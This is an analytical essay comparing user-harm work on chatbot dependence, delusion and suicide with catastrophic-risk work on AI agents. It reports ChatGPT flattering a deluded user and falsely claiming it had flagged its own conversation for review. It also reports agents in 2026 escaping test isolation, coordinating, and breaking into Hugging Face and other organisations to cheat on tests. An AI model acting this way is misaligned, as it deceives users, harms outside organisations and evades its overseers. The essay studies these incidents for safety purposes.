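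Researchers outside the company had written about attachment to chatbots for decades. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He later wrote that even brief use could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", by which he meant the belief that the program understood them.

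By 2021 researchers were also studying Replika itself. Vivian Ta and colleagues (2020) studied 1,854 reviews of the app and surveyed 66 users, who mostly described companionship and emotional support. Marita Skjuve and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 users and found that some had moved from curiosity to real attachment. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 forum posts from 2017 to 2021. Some users felt that their Replika had needs of its own and that they had to look after it, much as people do in unhealthy human relationships.

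These were small studies of people who had chosen to use the app and to write about it, so they could not measure how common dependence was. They appeared in journals of medical informatics, human-computer interaction and media studies, which AI safety researchers had little reason to read.

### What OpenAI's investigators looked for

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said it assigned human investigators to specific categories of harm, and gave fraud and scams as its example. Much of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is still about scams, including romance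 scammers' use of ChatGPT to write more engaging messages.

This list resembles the priorities of a social media company, where many trust and safety staff learned the job. Each item involves a culprit, whose account the company can usually ban, and often a victim who can complain. But when a user becomes dependent or deluded, the user is a willing participant and the harmful messages come from the company's own product. Nobody else sees these messages, and each may look harmless on its own.

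OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) recounts the case of Micky Small, a writer who had not signed up for a companion app but was using ChatGPT to work on screenplays. In the spring of 2025, it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes". She thought this was crazy, but the chatbot insisted. It told her that she was 42,000 years old, and over two months she came to find its story compelling. She later recovered. A search for fraudsters would have missed her conversations because they involved no fraud.

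Inheritance from social media can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook had been using software to detect suicidal posts since 2017, and OpenAI could have borrowed that practice too. But private conversations are more sensitive than posts, and the company would have needed staff to act on what it found.

OpenAI received its first warnings in March 2025, when Altman and other executives got emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some senior staff to look into it.

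### How common is the harm?

OpenAI's first study of its users' emotional wellbeing grew out of tests of a more humanlike voice mode. The company gave outside testers early access in 2024, and some told the voice mode "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. Safety researchers at OpenAI then worked with human-computer interaction specialists at MIT to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long trial with 981 people.

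Voice made little difference, though the researchers had expected it to matter. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names.

That finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or loneliness and heavy use may have made each other worse. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

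The researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company added the reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm.

The critics' concern about rigour was reasonable, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it shouldn't need much proof. OpenAI could also have gathered better evidence by showing reminders to a random half of its heaviest users and checking whether they spent less time on ChatGPT and felt better. By comparison, Anthropic's weapons trial had only eight to ten people in each group. Small groups are enough to detect a large effect, but AI companies seem readier to act on limited evidence when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

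The severe cases became public mainly through journalism. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that such crises happen, but not how often, because the people who contacted reporters or appeared in court records were not a representative sample. Some would probably have become ill anyway, and other cases must have gone unreported.

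In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates based on a sample of conversations. The table applies them to the roughly 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and to a hypothetical product test with 10,000 people.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Among 800 million users | Among 10,000 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 7 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |
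| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |

The groups may overlap, so adding them together could count some people twice. They have also probably grown as the product has gained users. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the last group at 1.35 million, based on a newer figure of 900 million users.

At rates this low, a product test can miss a serious problem. If a new version of ChatGPT raised the rate of possible psychosis or mania by half, the expected number of people showing signs among 10,000 testers would rise from 7 to 10 or 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI would need about 112,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it released that version to everyone, 280,000 more people would show these signs each week. OpenAI has enough users to run a test that large,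 but it also has to know what to count, and a test of whether people like the replies would not count these signs.

The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, so a product this popular would have many users with psychosis even if it were harmless. The two numbers measure different things, since someone with schizophrenia may show no sign of it in a given week's chats. OpenAI's figure is best used as a rough count of the people for whom a bad reply could be especially dangerous. Clinicians told the Times that this group may be much larger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

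OpenAI also chose what to measure and publish. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more likely to publish findings that make them look good.

Along with the estimates, OpenAI reported test scores for an update it had made to GPT-5 that month. In difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 27% to 92%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. In conversations about emotional reliance, it rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had built these tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the low starting scores overstate how often ordinary users got bad replies. The high final scores may also overstate how well the updated model responds, because OpenAI wrote both the tests and the standard it was training the model to meet.

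### Evidence of benefit

Companion chatbots help some people, possibly including some of the most vulnerable. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika when it ran on GPT-3, a pairing that had worried Krueger. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on users' own accounts, but many reports of harm have the same limitations.

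There is stronger evidence for chatbots designed as therapy. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to either use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved more in the Therabot group. Because the assignment was random, the chatbot probably caused the difference. But the researchers watched the conversations and could step in, which OpenAI can't do for hundreds of millions of people. The trial was also probably too small to detect rare, severe harms.

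Many people also use chatbots because they can't find or afford anything else. Michigan Public cites a survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. If a company made its chatbot refuse all emotional conversations, many of these people would lose help.

### The deaths that reached court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that had romantic and sexual conversations with him, and that the company had designed it to seem human and failed to protect children. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the claims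 proceed.

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, a co-defendant that had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Because of the settlement, no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and talked to it about suicide the following spring. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. His parents allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened.

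OpenAI denied responsibility. According to PolitiFact, it said Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for self-harm. The claim about risk factors matters for deciding what caused his death, but the argument about terms is hard to reconcile with the company's later work, which treats suicidal users as people to help rather than as rule-breakers.

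If the allegation about flagged messages is true, OpenAI had a detector but nobody with a duty to respond to what it flagged. That would be a vacancy in Abbott's sense, even though the company had several safety teams.

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. They allege that ChatGPT drove people, some with no earlier mental illness, to suicide or harmful delusions, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings (Fortune, 2025). A later suit concerns Austin Gordon, who died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT (404 Media, *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT*). Most of these people were adults, but SB 243's break reminders and most proposed chatbot laws protect only minors.

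### A million words with ChatGPT

The most detailed public analysis of one of these episodes came from someone who had worked on dangerous capabilities. It concerned Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, who spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout a conversation of more than a million words. He gave up the belief with the help of Google's chatbot Gemini, which had not been part of that conversation.

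Steven Adler, who left OpenAI at the end of 2024, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins with Brooks telling ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI after he realised it had misled him. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation and that people at the company would review it as a "high-severity incident". This was false. ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. The reply was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check.

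Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about severe psychological harm and offered them the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked for someone in trust and safety or the legal department, and got a general message saying that chatbots make mistakes and suggesting a thumbs-down for bad answers. In a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, OpenAI did not respond to 19 of 20 reports of harmful content (CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). Brooks had evidence that safety researchers would have wanted, but it never seems to have reached them. This is one way that separating the staff who shape the model from the staff who deal with users can do damage.

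Adler also ran the conversation through classifiers, programs that label text automatically, which OpenAI and MIT had developed and published for their study of emotional wellbeing. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as telling Brooks how special he was. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler said that OpenAI had tools capable of detecting the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

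Adler's main contribution was to investigate the model as well as the user. Trust and safety reviewers usually ask whether a user has broken the rules, and Brooks had not. People who test models for dangerous behaviour ask what the model did, whether its claims about itself were true, and whether any monitor detected the problem. By asking these questions, Adler turned Brooks's bad experience into a list of faults that engineers could fix. He recommended checking regularly that chatbots describe their own abilities honestly, sending classifier results to people who can act on them, and encouraging users to start new chats before a long one goes wrong.

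Adler's analysis is limited because he studied one extreme case and knew how it ended. The classifiers' scores would be more informative if compared with scores from ordinary conversations, since ChatGPT was agreeing too readily with almost everyone that spring. A classifier that labels half of all conversations as over-validating would produce far too many alarms to be useful. Adler is also not a clinician, and a transcript can't show why Brooks became deluded when most heavy users did not.

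Other people with a background in alignment have built tests that can cover many cases. In August 2025, Tim Hua, an alignment researcher, had one model play nine users with worsening symptoms of psychosis and compared how other models replied. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, often encouraging the delusions. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, but researchers can repeat the test on every new model without putting anyone at risk.

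Adler's career complicates the idea of two separate camps. He was working on safety policy at OpenAI during the Replika dispute and remembered the users' posts years later. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, then joined Anthropic's alignment team in early 2026. Anthropic evidently thought her experience was relevant to alignment.

There is also some evidence that colleagues don't look down on this work. When Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, employees came up to him at lunch to say how much it mattered, and some offered to help. But this was research on the model's behaviour, led by an executive, and support staff answering emails like Brooks's may get less admiration.

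### Lawsuits, erotica and human reviewers in 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states may have an easier task than the families because they can argue that OpenAI misled the public, and don't have to prove what caused a particular death.

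A week before the eight states sued, the advocacy group Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections that OpenAI launched in August. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the group found the promised guardrails were not working properly. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the failures included suicide safeguards that did not alert parents.

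The argument over Replika returned in October 2025, when Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, ending the approach OpenAI had taken since 2021. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI announced the feature before hearing from a new council of outside experts, which it planned to ask how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. It missed its December launch date, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely.

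Both sides of that dispute still have a reasonable case. Most adults can presumably read or write erotica without coming to harm, and a ban treats them like children. But an age check doesn't protect a lonely adult who falls in love with a chatbot, and sexual attachment may make the chatbot harder to leave. A trial could have tested whether it does by randomly varying access to the feature among consenting adults before a general launch.

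OpenAI now searches for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which creates work for human reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. One former reviewer felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a week would take 200,000 hours, or 5,000 full-time staff. Software therefore has to select which conversations a person sees, and its mistakes matter more than the reviewers' skill.

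More review of conversations would also reduce privacy. Some people already read ChatGPT conversations for an unrelated purpose, improving the models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that these chats can include sensitive personal information. Someone who learns that strangers may read their messages might stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and might not tell anyone else.

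OpenAI has published little about what its reviews achieve. It said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, gave no breakdown. Without knowing how many threats the reviewers saw or how many referrals were justified, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

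### Following risk through a conversation

Safety failures in long conversations have been the hardest to fix. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" as a conversation went on. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 that autumn and found its advice much better than GPT-4o's, but said the model still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

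A 2026 preprint from the City University of New York and King's College London compared five models in conversations with a deluded user. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro became riskier as the conversations went on, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly (SoftwareSeni summarises the results). Newer models have since replaced these, but the comparison shows that a long conversation doesn't have to weaken a chatbot's safeguards.

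One approach is to have a second model read the whole conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a small feasibility study in which Claude Opus 4.1 checked each new message, along with everything before it, for signs that the user was forming a one-sided relationship with the chatbot. This catches patterns that a filter reading single messages would miss, but checking every message several times would be expensive at ChatGPT's scale.

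In May 2026 OpenAI introduced something similar for the most dangerous situations. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a specially trained model writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). For example, if someone talks on Monday about wanting to die and asks an apparently innocent question about medicines on Tuesday, the summary can prompt ChatGPT to answer more carefully. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should use it.

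OpenAI reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were in earlier conversations. These are relative gains, and the company did not publish the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, a large difference for someone in crisis.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional reliance, so they would not have been designed for cases like those of Brooks or Small. Keeping a note that someone is suicidal is easier to justify than keeping one that they seem too fond of a chatbot, and a mistaken note about dependence would be intrusive. Protection against the slower harms therefore still depends mostly on how the model behaves by default.

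OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where an attacker can also spread a dangerous request over several harmless-looking conversations. A technique that the company developed with suicide-prevention experts could therefore help stop someone from building a weapon.

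## What work on user harm overlooked

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 track risk across a person's conversations with ChatGPT. Two months later, OpenAI's models attacked another company during an internal test, when no customer was using them. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. User-harm work and AI ethics mostly study products and the people they affect, so their usual methods had almost no chance of finding this behavior. Three years earlier, some critics of catastrophic-risk work had also argued that rogue AI was too remote a danger to be a priority.

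### Sceptical predictions and the record

In 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, three Montreal academics and a Google vice-president published a detailed reply, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe out humanity, but called this "an extremely unlikely scenario". They were not writing on behalf of AI ethics as a field.

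Their main argument came from biology, where one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. In their view, AI could do none of these to humans while it depended on them for power stations, chips and repairs. People would first have to automate the whole economy, give AI control of weapons of mass destruction or build far more infrastructure for it. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

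No AI has come close to causing extinction, and AI still depends on people in the way the essay describes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work on OpenAI's computers, where staff could shut them down. But three years without a disaster is weak evidence about how likely a rare disaster is. If the chance of one were 1% a year, three years would still pass without one 97% of the time.

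The checkpoints look less useful now. All of them are large physical changes, and none would have warned that agents were about to leave a test environment and break into another company. A break-in is very far from extinction, so it doesn't refute the forecast. But Richards and colleagues expected people to know in advance when the danger was becoming credible, and OpenAI discovered this attack eight days after its agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The essay also treats rogue AI as hypothetical and lists cybersecurity among the present concerns that talk of extinction would crowd out, but the July attack involved both rogue AI and cybersecurity.

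Richards and colleagues compared worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on any probability, however small. The comparison works only against people who think the probability is tiny. Someone who accepts a figure like the Future Fund's 15% doesn't need infinite stakes to justify working on the problem, so the real disagreement is about the probability.

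Richards and colleagues also thought that planning around distant forecasts was impractical because the unknowns multiply. Reward hacking is a counterexample. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described it in 2016, and OpenAI names it as a main cause of the July attack, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test. In the ten years between, researchers had a name for the problem and some ways to look for it, but evidently no solution. Richards and colleagues could fairly reply that reward hacking was already a practical problem in 2016. They did not want research on existential risk to stop, and they supported work on detecting manipulative behaviour that engineers never intended.

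The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers objected to the pause letter on the grounds that harm came from people and companies, not from AI acting as an agent. That claim now needs amending, because by OpenAI's account no human told its agents to attack Hugging Face. But people at OpenAI chose to run the test without the usual safeguards, so Gebru and her co-authors are still right that the responsibility lies with people and companies.

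Their other claim, that talk of all-powerful machines advertises the companies' products, has held up rather well. The attack that OpenAI (2026) disclosed was a real danger, but the announcement was also partly an advertisement, because it encouraged security teams to apply for access to the company's models.

*Stochastic Parrots* denied that language models understand what they write. Whether or not that is right, models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The paper did not claim this was impossible, but anyone who took it as reassurance about hacking was mistaken.

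### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran many agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, on isolated computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents got around the isolation, left one another messages and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. METR later estimated that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

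The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task seems impossible might have prevented much of the trouble, and OpenAI is now training its models to report such tasks. Some agents refused to join, writing that the attack was unethical. One that hesitated went ahead after another agent gave it permission.

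Several people had a chance to notice. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face's security staff, helped by their own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the company made the connection to the intrusion the next day.

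Ordinary computer security caught the attack. Alignment researchers had a suitable tool, software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved its monitoring.

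Protections built for customers would have helped too. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make its model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test. The company had left these protections off to measure everything the model could do. Catastrophic-risk work had the best means of detecting the attack, but its testing had also created the danger.

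#### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

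Claude's behaviour varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously sees a hopeful trend, but the three accidents differed, so they aren't a controlled comparison of the models.

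The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance. User-harm researchers face the same difficulty when they look for rare signs of psychosis among millions of users.

Even Anthropic's targeted search was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

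Rates can be far higher. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it with internet access deliberately switched on, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic considered its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also sent Congress a letter calling them "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked it back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

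### Why audits and content rules miss these harms

An audit like *Gender Shades* needs a product that outsiders can use, people it may treat badly, and an output that auditors can compare with the right answer. OpenAI's prototype had no customers, so outside auditors could not have queried it. The people at risk worked for a company that had no part in the test. An auditor who graded only the agents' final answers could have marked them correct, because the harm came from what the agents did to reach them.

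Content rules, which sort requests and replies by what they contain, have a related weakness because a request for help analysing an attack can look much like a request for help carrying one out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced restrictions. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a leading American company's model, but that model's restrictions on hacking hindered this, according to Fortune (2026). The defenders then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

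Lawmakers can leave the same gap. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires companies to report certain incidents only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack its sponsors cited might therefore not have been reportable.

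Some dangers leave no incident to report. For example, catastrophic-risk researchers worry that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can check the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. User complaints could not have revealed this, because nobody had been harmed.

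Besides auditing systems, AI ethics researchers interview workers and ask companies to document how they build their systems. Better documentation could have shown which tests ran without monitors, but most of their demands concern training data and effects on the public. Few people outside catastrophic-risk work were asking what unreleased models did overnight on a company's own computers.

METR has been trying a method that doesn't depend on a model's release. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. For risks from misalignment, METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than checking one model when it goes on sale. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September,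 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues for rating the risk from misaligned models as "low". Its claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists reasons these claims could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and behave better as a result.

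Outside reviewers of catastrophic risk have to judge whether an argument is sound, because they can't count catastrophes that haven't happened the way clinicians can count bad replies about suicide. In October, three METR researchers agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their conclusion will become less reassuring as the models improve.

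The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Consistent with that concern, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a cybersecurity specialist, notes that for eleven months Anthropic missed a gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons.

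Jurkovic and colleagues based their relatively lightweight review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

### What the critics saw first

Ethics scholars had warned for years that companies should not be trusted to check themselves. Google's treatment of *Stochastic Parrots* taught Gebru and Mitchell that an employer can control what its researchers publish. In 2026 catastrophic-risk evaluators met a milder form of the same problem. METR had extensive access to company data for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible,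 but the removal leaves readers unable to check the conclusions.

OpenAI also limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That excluded the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster.

In November OpenAI invited METR and three other organisations to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training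 data. It has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Critics also drew attention early to who gains from AI and who is harmed by it. In 2023 the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers raised the issues of exploited workers and undisclosed training data. A year later *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, argued that an ethical critique of AI should start with the technology giants' growing power, and that talk of doom makes harms such as privacy violations and the loss of creative work look trivial. These concerns don't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. But even these medical ethicists did not mention chatbots' effects on mental health, so attention to present harms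 did not guarantee that anyone would notice this one.

Catastrophic-risk forecasts have also failed. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a poor guide to companion chatbots because it played down the harm from systems that only make recommendations.

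The 2026 incidents also only partly match the older warnings. Agents that collect passwords and access to pursue a narrow goal resemble Bostrom's paperclip machine. They look much less like Cotra's Schemers, which hide plans of their own, because OpenAI's agents wrote their intentions where a monitor could have read them. Anthropic saw no sign in its first three incidents that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own.

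### What each method can detect

| What there is to find | Who can find it | Why other methods miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that makes more mistakes about one group of people | Auditors who compare results between groups | Tests for weapons or hacking skills don't compare groups |
| A delusion that deepens over weeks | Clinicians and researchers who read long conversations and follow up with the user | A capability test ends with a score and has no patient |
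| Exploited workers behind a product | Researchers who interview workers | A model's behaviour reveals nothing about their pay or conditions |
| A dangerous skill in a model that no customer has used | Evaluators of dangerous capabilities | There are no complaints, victims or public outputs to study |
| Cheating or secret cooperation during training | Alignment researchers who monitor agents' reasoning and actions | The final answers can look normal |
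| Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test | Researchers who study what happens inside the model | An audit would record the good behaviour and pass the model |

The methods also differ in when they find problems. Researchers can test a model for hacking skills before its release, but only if they think to test for them. A study of emotional reliance needs people who have used a chatbot for weeks, so its results usually come after the harm has begun. But users also report problems that no evaluator was looking for, as they did within hours of ChatGPT starting to call them geniuses.

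## Whether dividing the work costs more than it saves

No single method finds every kind of harm, so people who work on AI safety have to divide the work. Dividing it between catastrophes and harm to users could have three drawbacks: one group may take attention and money from the other, some problems may be neither group's responsibility, and both groups may pay for the same research.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

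In 2023 many critics said that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter, though only the third experiment used all three measures.

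The extinction stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them worry less about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read the stories rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

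Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the drop in the second experiment just missed the threshold (p = 0.051). This is weak evidence of distraction, because the result is borderline and a larger experiment did not repeat it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is still too strong. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

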